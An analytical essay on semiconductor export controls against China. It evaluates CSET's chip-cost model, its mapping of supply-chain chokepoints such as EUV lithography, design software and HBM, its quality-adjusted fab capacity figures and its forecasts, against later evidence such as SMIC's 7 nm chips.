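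Shortages also lead companies to keep running old chips for as long as the chips earn more than their electricity costs. In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reported that American AI companies could not get enough chips.

### How the prices have held up

Scotten Jones, whose company sells cost models to the chip industry, checked the report's wafer prices in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020). He objected that CSET had assumed the same split between equipment costs, other costs and profit at every node. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years. By 2020 it had fully written off its 90 nm machines and kept much of the saving as profit, while its 5 nm machines were still a heavy expense. Jones concluded that CSET's price was too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though neither was off by a factor of ten. Correcting the prices would make old chips more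 expensive relative to new ones, which supports Khan and Mann's case.

A bigger problem is that the model uses production costs, while AI developers pay market prices. The model's 5 nm chip costs $426 to produce. Epoch AI puts the 2023 price of an H100, a real 5 nm chip, at about $30,000. The difference includes Nvidia's profit, more elaborate packaging, and memory, which the model's production costs omit.

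Electricity matters much less when a chip costs $30,000. A chip that draws 1,000 watts around the clock uses about 26,000 kilowatt-hours in three years. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2,600, less than a tenth of the purchase price. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compared American and Chinese data centres and found that hardware and construction explained nearly all the difference in cost. It treated electricity and water as "essentially rounding errors".

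Suppose older chips needed ten times as much electricity for the same work, at a cost of $26,000 over three years. If a state-backed manufacturer sold those chips at close to cost, their owner might spend little more in total than an American company that pays Nvidia's price. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the larger buildings and cooling systems that the extra power would require, but it shows how much of the 2020 penalty depends on both sides buying at cost. Margins also matter among American companies. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025, partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners.

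Even cheap electricity can be a constraint, because the supply has to be built. The Colossus supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. A system with the same computing capacity but a tenth of the energy efficiency would need 3,000 megawatts. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 each year, almost entirely because of better chips. A developer whose chips are five years behind that trend needs about 4.3 times as much power for the same performance.

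Performance per dollar is improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar improved little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, the chip on which Khan and Mann based their model, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful and so about 37 times as cost-effective. If the trend continues, a country that can buy only today's chips at today's prices will, in five years, be paying about seven times as much as its competitors for the same performance.

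But smaller transistors explain less of this progress than they used to. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the cost per transistor had been nearly flat for several leading-edge nodes and was rising at TSMC's newest ones. More of the gain therefore has to come from better designs, some of which a country with older factories can adopt.

### Memory and the 12 nm design study

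Memory has improved much more slowly than calculation speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data move between memory and processor) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, calculation speed increases about 127-fold in ten years, but bandwidth only about eightfold. Khan and Mann's assumption that equal numbers of transistors do equal work is weakest when a chip spends much of its time waiting for memory.

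*Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, uses this to argue against relying on advanced nodes. It first estimates how much faster a 3 nm chip would be than a 12 nm chip of the same size, about 800 mm². It divides the work into operations limited by memory bandwidth, by calculation and by other delays. It then combines them with a standard formula, Amdahl's law, dividing each type's share of the running time by the speed-up that the new node gives it.

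For language models, the researchers assumed shares of 26 percent for bandwidth, 64 percent for calculation and 10 percent for delays. Calculation becomes 14.5 times faster at 3 nm. Bandwidth does not improve at all, because a designer can attach the same memory to a 12 nm chip. If delays shrink by a factor of about 2.6, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

Moore's law would suggest a factor of eight over three generations. From 7 nm to 3 nm the gain is only 1.45.

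The speed-up depends heavily on how much time goes to calculation and how much to bandwidth. In a test on Nvidia's older V100 GPU, BERT, an early transformer, spent 72 percent of its time on calculation and 25 percent on bandwidth, which gives a speed-up of about 3.2 in the same formula. A speech-recognition network spent 80 percent of its time on calculation, which gives about 4.5. So 2.9 is a reasonable estimate for some work, but other work can speed up more.

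The researchers then asked whether a better design could make up the difference. They simulated a 12 nm chip called Galileo, which drops GPU features that neural networks don't need. Its cores also send data directly to the cores that will use it, which reduces memory traffic. In the simulations, one version was competitive with Nvidia's 7 nm A100, and a larger one with the 5 nm H100, on a standard set of tests that includes image classification, recommendation and language.

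| | 12 nm Galileo against A100 | 12 nm Galileo against H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 498 mm² against 840 mm² | 830 mm² against 840 mm² |
| Memory | 16 GB against 40 GB | 32 GB against 80 GB |
| Average training speed | 2.2 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| Average inference speed | 2.5 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Energy efficiency in training | 6 times as good | 3 times as good |

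If a manufacturer could build this chip and it performed as simulated, a country with 12 nm factories could train many kinds of network about as fast, chip for chip, as a country with H100s. The chip would also use less electricity, which would remove the main source of the penalty in Khan and Mann's model.

There are several reasons for caution. The larger Galileo was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to today's language models. The H100 is faster there because it automatically converts numbers to an 8-bit format, which the researchers think Galileo could also do. The study covers training on a single machine, whereas frontier developers train on thousands of chips. It also compares an unbuilt design with chips that have had years of software development, and the researchers acknowledge that software is a major hurdle for any rival to Nvidia.

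A good design also works at any node. By the study's estimates, language-model workloads run 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast at 5 nm as at 12 nm, so a company with access to TSMC could restore most of its lead by making a specialised chip at 5 nm.

The study also doesn't contradict CSET's definition of state-of-the-art chips, since 12 nm is well within the 16 nm limit. It is evidence that a country can do without 5 nm chips, but it provides little evidence about a country limited to 28 nm chips, for which the penalty in Khan's table is fivefold.

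### Clusters of weaker chips

A developer can also make up for weak chips by using more of them. The cost model allows for this crudely, since its 16 nm "chip" stands for six real ones, but it assumes the six work together as well as one. In training, chips divide the work and repeatedly exchange results, which takes time.

Suppose that each step of a training run on 1,000 fast chips takes 0.8 seconds of calculation and 0.2 seconds of exchanging data between chips. A developer replaces them with 5,000 chips that are each a fifth as fast. Calculation still takes 0.8 seconds, but if the larger network doubles the exchange time to 0.4 seconds, each step takes 1.2 seconds. To get back to one second, the developer needs about 6,700 of the slower chips, or 6.7 times the original number instead of 5, even if adding chips doesn't slow the exchange further. Faster links between chips would reduce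 that number, so networking equipment can partly substitute for better chips.

Huawei has taken this approach. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips into one system, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs. In ChinaTalk's comparison, the hardware for an American data centre, including nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks, would cost just over $5.6 billion. The hardware for a Chinese one would cost nearly $4.2 billion, about 25 percent less, but would include many fewer systems. ChinaTalk concluded that American data centres are much more cost-efficient, though it warned that the result is very sensitive to hardware prices, which companies do not disclose.

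A weaker chip does little to hold back an AI developer if its price falls in proportion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips intended for China. It estimated that Chinese laboratories with access to the B30A could have supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost by buying more chips. Poor performance per dollar and per watt, which Khan and Mann tried to measure, does hold developers back, but limiting each chip's performance does not necessarily cause either.

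Comparing calculation speed alone can also mislead. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that also counts memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on this index, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6 times. A system with slow processors but good memory and links may therefore be more useful than its calculation speed suggests.

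Huawei's largest installations are still comparatively small. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. That gap reflects how many chips Huawei can get as well as how good they are. A country short of advanced factories may not have enough chips to make up for their lower quality.

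## Finding where the supply of chips and tools is concentrated

If many firms in many countries can sell a country advanced chips, or the machines to make them, a refusal by a few does little to limit its supply. For the December 2019 paper, Khan borrowed two theories about when a refusal does matter.

### Hubs and strategic assets

One theory, from Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), describes the world economy as networks of nodes, such as banks or firms, joined by ties. A few nodes, the hubs, have far more ties than the rest. A newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, and over the years this advantage grows large. Banks use the messaging service SWIFT, for example, largely because other banks use it. Hubs also see more of what is going on, so they learn faster, which gives others another reason to connect to them.

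Firms build hubs for profit and convenience, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in America. The penalties mattered because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States.

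A government can make a hub inside its borders cut off another country only if it has the domestic institutions to do so. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could make financial messaging services cut off a target. On the internet, the United States could get information from the companies that act as hubs, but it lacked the institutions to make them exclude another country.

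Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The CSET analysts also wanted influence over how China used imported chips, but their main proposal was to deny it the means of making its own. Denial requires a longer-lasting chokepoint, because it has to hold for years, whereas a threat can succeed in a week of negotiations.

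Farrell and Newman studied financial messaging and the internet in detail, but not chips, and mentioned supply chains in a footnote as an area with anecdotal evidence. They excluded commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Chipmaking tools fall somewhere between those commodities and the networks they studied. The tools have few suppliers, but unlike a bank, which gains when another bank joins SWIFT, a fab does not gain directly when its rival buys the same lithography machine.

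The other theory, which Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding were then about to publish, fits chips more closely. It explains when an asset is "strategic", meaning that private firms left to themselves will not protect the national interest in it. Khan was interested in the case where a firm buys from the best foreign supplier and ignores the risk to its country if that supplier is cut off. Dafoe and Ding's conditions for this kind of dependence are concentrated foreign suppliers, "low price elasticity" of both demand and supply, and broad, continuing flows of the good. Low elasticity means that when the price rises, buyers still purchase almost as much, because nothing else will do, and other producers cannot make much more.

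### What makes an input a chokepoint

To find the chokepoints, Khan and colleagues rated China's capabilities in each part of the supply chain and picked out those they rated low or worse. In an endnote they added that a chokepoint is more robust if the item is tangible and difficult to steal or copy, expensive, dependent on know-how that nobody has written down, and made by few suppliers. Together with the two theories, this gives five questions to ask of any input:

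1. Can a fab make advanced chips without it, or with a substitute?
2. Are the suppliers few, and do they all answer to governments that would act together?
3. Could another firm start making it soon?
4. Could the target country steal or copy it?
5. Does the target need a continuing supply?

A monopoly alone is not enough to make a tool a useful policy lever. In 2019 only American firms made wafer-marking systems, which use a laser to put identifying marks on wafers. The market was worth about $500,000 a year, and Khan and colleagues thought that other countries, including China, could easily develop such a simple machine.

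EUV lithography passes nearly every test. It is weaker on the need for a continuing supply, because a machine keeps working for years after delivery. This weakness made little difference for China, which had never received an EUV machine, but it matters more for immersion machines, which Chinese fabs already owned. Fabs use up photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafer, so they have to keep buying it. Khan compared it to the ink cartridges in a printer. Japanese firms had 90 percent of the market, so even a fab with a full set of machines would depend on continued deliveries from Japan.

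Chip design software is necessary and has few suppliers, but it is intangible and can be copied, so the objections to controlling AI software partly apply to it. A stolen copy becomes outdated, however, because designers need new versions for each new manufacturing process.

### The map in 2019 and 2020

Khan and Flynn used a commercial database of fabs to count the chipmakers that, as of 2019, had or planned to have capacity at each node or a more advanced one.

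| Node reached | Start of mass production | Chipmakers | Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 16 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 0 |

The last three were TSMC, Samsung and Intel, but only TSMC and Samsung were making 5 nm chips. Intel hoped to do so within several years.

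Part of the drop near the bottom of the table could be due to timing, because slower firms had not yet had time to follow. Including planned capacity reduces this problem, and at least one firm had clearly decided not to follow. GlobalFoundries, the leading foundry operator in the United States, announced in 2018 that it would not go below 12 nm.

The toolmakers were fewer still. In December 2019 Khan reported that three countries (the United States, Japan and the Netherlands) held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and that six firms held 78 percent:

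- Applied Materials (United States): 18.8 percent
- ASML (Netherlands): 17.6 percent
- Lam Research (United States): 16.8 percent
- Tokyo Electron (Japan): 16.7 percent
- KLA (United States): 6.4 percent
- Nikon (Japan): about 2 percent

Nikon's small share shows why total sales are a poor guide to a supplier's importance. It was the only firm besides ASML that sold immersion lithography machines, so a ban that Japan didn't join would have left China with a supplier. Chipmakers also spent more on immersion machines than on EUV machines in 2019, $5.8 billion compared with $3.1 billion, according to Khan and colleagues.

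Their January 2021 report extended the map to the whole supply chain. These are its estimates for some of the main segments, with each firm assigned to the country of its headquarters:

| Segment | Share of the industry's value | Leading countries or regions | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5% | United States 96% | under 1% |
| Licensed design blocks | 0.9% | United States 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
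| Wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16%, Europe 14% | 4% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% |

The fabrication row looks fairly evenly spread because it includes every kind of chip, from simple sensors to processors. TSMC, Samsung and Intel had virtually all the capacity for making advanced logic chips (those that calculate rather than store data) at 10 nm or below.

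Design software accounts for only 1.5 percent of the industry's value, yet nobody can design a modern chip without it. An input's price says little about the harm its absence would cause, because the stages of chipmaking depend on one another. As a simplification, a fab's output is limited by its scarcest input:

output = the smallest of (lithography, etching, photoresist, wafers, ...),

where each quantity is the number of chips that the fab's supply of that input allows. If one of them is zero, so is the output, however much the fab has of the rest. This is what makes a narrow control attractive. It also means that the controlling governments need only one strong chokepoint, while the target has to replace them all.

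The 96 percent figure depends on how one assigns firms to countries. Mentor Graphics, one of the three big suppliers of design software, belonged to the German company Siemens, but CSET's estimate shows no European share of the market, so CSET must have counted the firm as American. Mentor's engineers and products were probably still subject to American law, which is what matters for an export control.

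Supply also varied more between types of equipment than the totals show. The Chinese firm AMEC sold dry etching tools that TSMC used in its 7 nm and 5 nm processes, though not for the finest features. The United States had removed dry etching tools from its export control list in 2016 because China had become competitive in them. Khan and colleagues therefore listed only the most advanced kind, atomic layer etching, as a chokepoint. Their longer list included advanced ion implanters, inspection tools, and the electron-beam machines that write photomasks.

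Even ASML depended on others for the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers in its EUV machines. Khan recommended that the United States and Germany make sure they controlled exports of these parts too.

### Why so few firms can do it

Development costs explain much of this concentration. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new type of machine costs $6 billion to develop and the world's chipmakers will buy 300 of them. A single supplier would have to recover $20 million of that cost on each machine. If two suppliers each developed their own version and split the orders evenly, both would have to recover $40 million per machine. A market with few customers and high development costs may therefore have room for only one or two suppliers.

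The same applies to fabs, which cost more than $10 billion each at the leading edge. Khan and Flynn attributed as much as 80 percent of that to equipment, although they also cited an industry estimate of 57 percent. A fab has to sell a very large number of chips to earn this back. TSMC had 54 percent of the foundry market and was earning more and more per wafer, while GlobalFoundries, SMIC and the Taiwanese foundry UMC were earning less. TSMC could pay for its next generation of fabs with the profits from the last one.

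Know-how may be an even greater barrier than money. Khan judged from CSET's analysis and conversations with experts that China's lack of hands-on knowledge was a more critical problem than any shortage of funding, blueprints or machines to take apart. Engineers acquire this knowledge only by doing the work. Even a firm that buys the best machine has to learn to use it, and TSMC experimented for a long time before it could make chips with EUV at scale. Khan was unsure how quickly China could acquire such knowledge with a concerted effort.

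Leading firms also help one another stay ahead, and here the industry does resemble Farrell and Newman's networks. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to support its research on EUV. The same three chipmakers gave the top American design-software firms early access to the details of each new manufacturing process. Chinese design-software firms got the details later, sometimes incomplete or without enough support, so they could not offer a product that worked at the newest node. They therefore lost customers whose fees would have paid for a better one. According to Khan and colleagues, China's design-software firms employed about 300 engineers, while Synopsys alone had more than 5,000. When a start-up produced something useful, one of the big firms typically bought it.

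Political scientists have differed on how long such a position lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected imbalances in global networks to shrink as other players filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman disagreed about the short to medium term but accepted that networks may change in the longer run.

An export control can also weaken some of the forces that keep a market concentrated. New toolmakers normally struggle because customers prefer the market leader's machine. If a government bans sales of that machine to Chinese fabs, the fabs have a strong reason to buy a worse one from a local firm and help improve it. The local firm then gains its first customers, though it still needs money and know-how.

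### Counting transistors instead of wafers

China had 15.2 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019, more than Japan and not far behind Taiwan. It could still depend on other countries because capacity is usually measured by how many wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of what is on them.

Khan and Flynn therefore also calculated a quality-adjusted capacity:

quality-adjusted capacity = wafers per month × transistors per wafer.

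In a hypothetical world with two countries, Oldland processes 100,000 wafers a month and Newland processes 20,000, but Newland's node is four generations ahead. If each generation doubles transistor density, a Newland wafer carries 16 times as many transistors as an Oldland wafer.

| | Wafers per month | Share of wafers | Transistors per month (an Oldland wafer = 1) | Share of transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
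| Oldland | 100,000 | 83% | 100,000 | 24% |
| Newland | 20,000 | 17% | 320,000 | 76% |

Khan and Flynn's results for the real world show a similar reversal, though a less extreme one:

| Headquarters of the fab's owner | Share of wafers | Share of transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 17.4% | 42.8% |
| South Korea | 25.3% | 27.6% |
| United States | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Japan | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| China | 15.2% | 3.0% |
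| Others | 9.7% | 1.0% |

Dividing one column by the other gives the average transistor density of each country's wafers relative to the world average. The result is about 2.5 for Taiwan and 0.2 for China, so a typical Taiwanese wafer carried around 12 times as many transistors as a typical Chinese one, a gap of three to four generations.

The measure is better suited to judging who can produce large amounts of computing power than who can supply a car factory, which needs many cheap chips made on old machines. It also doesn't distinguish memory chips from logic chips. Khan and Flynn pointed out that Japan's near-leading capacity was all for memory, so a country with a high score can't necessarily make AI processors.

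The data have weaknesses too, most of which Khan and Flynn acknowledged. They treated all of a site's capacity as if it were at the most advanced node the site supported. Suppose a site processes 90,000 wafers a month at an old node and 10,000 at a node with four times the density. Its true output is equivalent to 130,000 old-node wafers, but they would have counted it as 400,000, about three times the true figure. This inflates the figures for both TSMC's and SMIC's mixed sites, so it is hard to know whether it overstates or understates China's share.

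They also counted a site's planned node before production there had begun, which probably did overstate China's capacity. By their figures, SMIC had 2.6 percent of the world's capacity at 16 nm and below, although they warned that much of it was "aspirational". In January 2021, Khan and colleagues put the capacity of SMIC's 14 nm lines at 6,000 wafers a month, or 0.2 percent of the world's logic capacity in that range. The two figures use different editions of the database and different categories, but a thirteenfold difference is too large to ignore. Neither measure accounts for low yields or idle machines, and Khan and colleagues reported that many Chinese fabs had both.

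Sorting fabs by location instead of owner changes the results again. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and others ran advanced fabs in China. Including them raises China's share of wafers from 15.2 to 22.6 percent, and its quality-adjusted share from 3.0 to 6.1 percent. Ownership better indicates who has the know-how and can decide to withdraw it. Location matters more in a crisis, when the Chinese government could seize the fabs and their machines, though it might lose the help of the foreign engineers who keep them running.

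So the 3.0 percent figure is less precise than it looks, and a different definition could double it. But these corrections would not bring China close to Taiwan's 42.8 percent, and the finding that no Chinese firm had capacity at 10 nm or below does not depend on the adjustment.

### What the map underweighted

Khan and colleagues did not expect memory to remain a major chokepoint for China. They reasoned that memory chips are easier to produce than logic chips and closer to a commodity, and that their makers compete mostly on price, which Chinese firms do well. The Chinese firm ChangXin was already building capacity to make 3 percent of the world's DRAM. Patents looked like a bigger obstacle than technology, but Chinese firms were acquiring licences.

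This was reasonable for the memory in a laptop, but AI chips came to depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked form of DRAM. The 2021 report's table of memory chips lists DRAM and flash storage but not HBM. By late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, HBM was the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the world could produce. That December, a Micron executive said the gap between demand and supply was the largest in 25 years in the industry.

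HBM fits the criteria for a chokepoint well. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it, all three are based in the United States or an allied country, and Epoch AI describes it as difficult for China to produce domestically. The same three firms led the ordinary DRAM market in 2019, so the map included the right companies, but it did not show how much harder their most advanced product would be to replace than their average one.

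Packaging was also more concentrated for AI chips than for chips in general. The 2021 report ranked packaging as the stage with the lowest barriers to entry and rated Chinese firms' capabilities as high. China had 21 percent of the market for contract packaging and testing. But AI chips need more elaborate packaging, and TSMC, which already made the processors, now does this for most of them too.

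The report's remark about the links between processor and memory hinted at the importance of memory and packaging, but its ranking of chokepoints did not reflect this. One reason may be that the report mapped the whole semiconductor industry, in which AI chips were then a small part. A map of the supply chain for AI chips alone might have given memory and packaging more weight.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is both a bottleneck, because buyers want more than suppliers can make, and a chokepoint, because suppliers can withhold it from a particular buyer. These are separate problems. If Micron and its rivals doubled their output, the shortage might end, but China would depend on them as much as before.

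### Concentration since 2020

Who leads in the supply of chips and chipmaking tools has changed little since the CSET papers. The table compares the papers' figures with recent ones, mostly from Epoch AI. The columns use different measures, so the table is a better guide to who leads than to trends.

| Stage | 2019 to 2021 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia and AMD dominate powerful GPUs | Nvidia has about half of AI chips sold and over 66% of computing capacity in use |
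| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung and Intel have nearly all advanced logic capacity | TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron lead in DRAM | The same three make most HBM |
| EUV lithography | ASML only | ASML only |
| Design software | US firms have 96% | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA have about 70% |

The software figures are the hardest to compare, since one covers all American firms and the other only the three largest. The 70 percent figure comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in a text republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* reports a slow decline in the American share as China and South Korea build their own design industries.

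Buyers have the most choice in chip design. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips, and Huawei accounted for roughly 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025. But all of these firms except Huawei rely on TSMC to make their chips. Huawei has had to use a separate manufacturing chain since American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. A new designer therefore competes with Nvidia but does not provide an alternative to TSMC, ASML or the three memory makers.

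Other countries also depend on China for some materials, most obviously minerals such as gallium. China produced more than 95 percent of the world's raw gallium in 2019.

### China's own list

Chinese writers named many of the same weaknesses before CSET did. In April 2018, the United States barred its companies from selling to the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE. Days later, *Science and Technology Daily*, which belongs to China's science ministry, began a series on imported technologies that foreigners could use to "strangle" China. By that summer, the newspaper had published 35 articles, each about a technology that Chinese firms could not yet replace.

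The series opened with lithography machines and went on to chips, photoresists and industrial software, including the programs engineers use to design chips. It matches the CSET map on these points, which is some evidence for both, because the newspaper could not have copied papers that did not yet exist. However, its writers had a reason to stress the gaps, since they wanted the country to invest in closing them.

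The two differ a good deal in other respects. The newspaper looked at all of Chinese industry, so it also covered gas turbines, lidar sensors and the main bearings of tunnel-boring machines. It gave no separate entry to HBM or advanced packaging, which suggests that CSET's analysts were not alone in underrating them. It also said little about which governments controlled the suppliers, a question that was central for CSET.

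The series in the Chinese science ministry's own newspaper had described the country's dependence on foreign lithography a year and a half before Khan's first paper appeared. This lessens the worry that publishing such a map tells the target where it is weak.

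## Judging how soon China could make its own

A chokepoint is useful only until the target country can make the item itself, so the analysts had to estimate how long China would need. Between December 2019 and January 2021, they published several forecasts, some about chipmaking machines and others about chips. The difference matters when judging the forecasts' accuracy, because a country's fabs can make advanced chips on imported machines long before the country can build the machines itself.

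### The forecasts and their conditions

| Source | Forecast | Condition | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, December 2019 | China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade | None stated | December 2029 |
| Khan, December 2019 | Chinese fabs are eventually limited to 90 nm at best | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands withhold advanced lithography, deposition, etching and process-control tools | No date |
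| CSET, April 2020 | China makes no state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade | The United States and its allies make a concerted effort to limit access | April 2030 |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Chinese fabs get no further than 7 nm for the foreseeable future | The Dutch government keeps blocking EUV machines | No date |
| Khan, January 2021 | China develops no commercial EUV machines for at least a decade, and perhaps never | The timing depends on what the United States, its allies and China do | January 2031 |

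The analysts were more confident in some of these estimates than in others. CSET wrote only that a concerted effort "could" hold China back for a decade, and Khan allowed for a surprise on EUV. The study behind the EUV estimate, CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, found serious weaknesses in nearly every type of Chinese tool but called catching up "not impossible". According to the study, the outcome depended on China's access to five "technological accelerants", such as components for the machines.

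Another problem with CSET's April 2020 forecast is its definition of state-of-the-art chips. The category included the 14 nm chips that SMIC was already making, so read literally, the forecast could come true only if SMIC lost that ability. But an endnote also describes the category as covering technology up to five years old. Under that description, the standard gets stricter every year, and by late 2026 even 5 nm chips, which firms introduced in 2020, no longer qualify.

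The analysts thought SMIC might lose some of its existing capacity. Khan and Flynn expected that without foreign repair services, China's imported machines for 45 nm and below would gradually wear out and the fabs using them would face closure. They calculated that losing all this capacity would cut China's share of the world's wafers from 15.2 to 10.6 percent and its share of transistors from 3.0 to 0.2 percent. By January 2021, Khan was calling this loss "more speculative" and noting that the machines could last for years.

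### Why the analysts expected slow progress

Khan and Flynn gave four reasons why China would struggle to build its own equipment industry, even with massive subsidies.

The first was that central planners would spend the money badly. SMIC's subsidies from 2014 to 2018 exceeded 40 percent of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3 percent for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. China's support for chipmakers was mostly cheap loans and equity for established companies, and state-owned firms that relied on such financing had a poor record of productivity and profit. Toolmakers received very little support.

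China also lacked engineers with the right experience. Its chipmakers had recruited perhaps a thousand from Taiwan, but Taiwan had no significant equipment industry to recruit from. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled the tools, their own experts would break the law by taking that knowledge to China. (Some had already done so in effect: Khan noted that former ASML employees had passed the company's intellectual property to a Chinese lithography firm, XTAL.)

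The third reason was technical complexity. Chinese firms made only a few of the dozens of types of tools a fab needs, and none were good enough for a leading fab. Even after a machine works, it can take years to become useful. ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010, but chipmakers could not use the technology for mass production until about 2020.

Finally, the leading toolmakers had a head start in customers, patents and know-how, which tends to sustain itself.

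The argument about subsidies became outdated fastest. In 2021 one toolmaker, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. That was more than the state fund had spent on all equipment and materials by 2017. More money doesn't guarantee better results, but within a year of the last forecast China was no longer neglecting the industry. The leading firms' head start also matters less when Chinese fabs cannot buy from them. Huawei has been funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pushing their machines into SMIC's fabs, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation. The arguments about know-how and complexity have held up better.

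### Fujian Jinhua and other precedents

The main precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a memory chipmaker whose new plant stopped work after the United States cut off its equipment and support in 2018. Khan and Flynn cited it as proof that a Chinese fab could not replace imported tools. The case is good evidence of what a fab can do in the months after a cutoff. Jinhua was still receiving its machines when the toolmakers' engineers left, so it had no working production line and no time to find alternatives.

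It is much weaker evidence about what a whole country can do in ten years, or about an established chipmaker such as SMIC, which already had running machines and staff who knew how to use them. Even after the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, its American suppliers could still get licences to sell it much of what it wanted.

Khan also cited the Soviet Union, a longer-running case. The CIA estimated in 1986 that the Soviets had spent $2 billion since the early 1970s on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs. They were still eight to nine years behind. The CIA thought that without the equipment they would have been another decade behind and made at least 90 percent fewer large chips. Khan concluded that the export controls could have succeeded with stricter enforcement. The case supports the view that it is hard for a country to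 build up chipmaking alone, though the Soviet Union had nothing like China's commercial electronics industry.

A more recent dispute suggests the opposite. In July 2019, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chipmaking materials, including photoresists and hydrogen fluoride, which put Samsung's fabs at risk. By May 2020, South Korean companies were developing their own hydrogen fluoride and finding other foreign suppliers. But hydrogen fluoride, like the processors in the Sunway supercomputer, is much easier to replace than a lithography machine, and the precedents differ mainly because they involve such different products.

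### SMIC's progress to 7 nm

In the first quarter of 2020, SMIC earned 1.3 percent of its revenue from 14 nm chips. By 2023 it was making 7 nm processors for Huawei's phones. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026), Huawei announced in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023. Some of those products may contain chips made with older processes, but the volume is clearly mass production.

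SMIC's success doesn't clearly refute CSET's forecast that China would make no such chips for a decade, because the forecast assumed that the allies would act together, and for three years they did not. Japan announced its controls on chipmaking equipment in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June 2023, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. Chinese fabs had been stockpiling equipment long before that. Khan inferred this in January 2021 because China was importing more American equipment than Taiwan was, despite having far less fab capacity.

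The controls are still incomplete. China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, and Chinese chipmakers were still buying large numbers of the less advanced machines, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

CSET's forecast therefore cannot be judged a success or a failure. If the decade starts in mid-2023, it ends in 2033, and SMIC began it at 7 nm instead of 14 nm. The 90 nm limit is untested for the same reason. It assumed that China would lose access to every kind of advanced tool.

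The predicted 7 nm limit is easier to judge because it was conditional on China having no EUV machines, and the Netherlands has not let China have one. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion machines and adopted EUV later, so Khan and Flynn were in effect predicting that Chinese fabs could match what TSMC had done without EUV. SMIC's 7 nm chips are consistent with that forecast.

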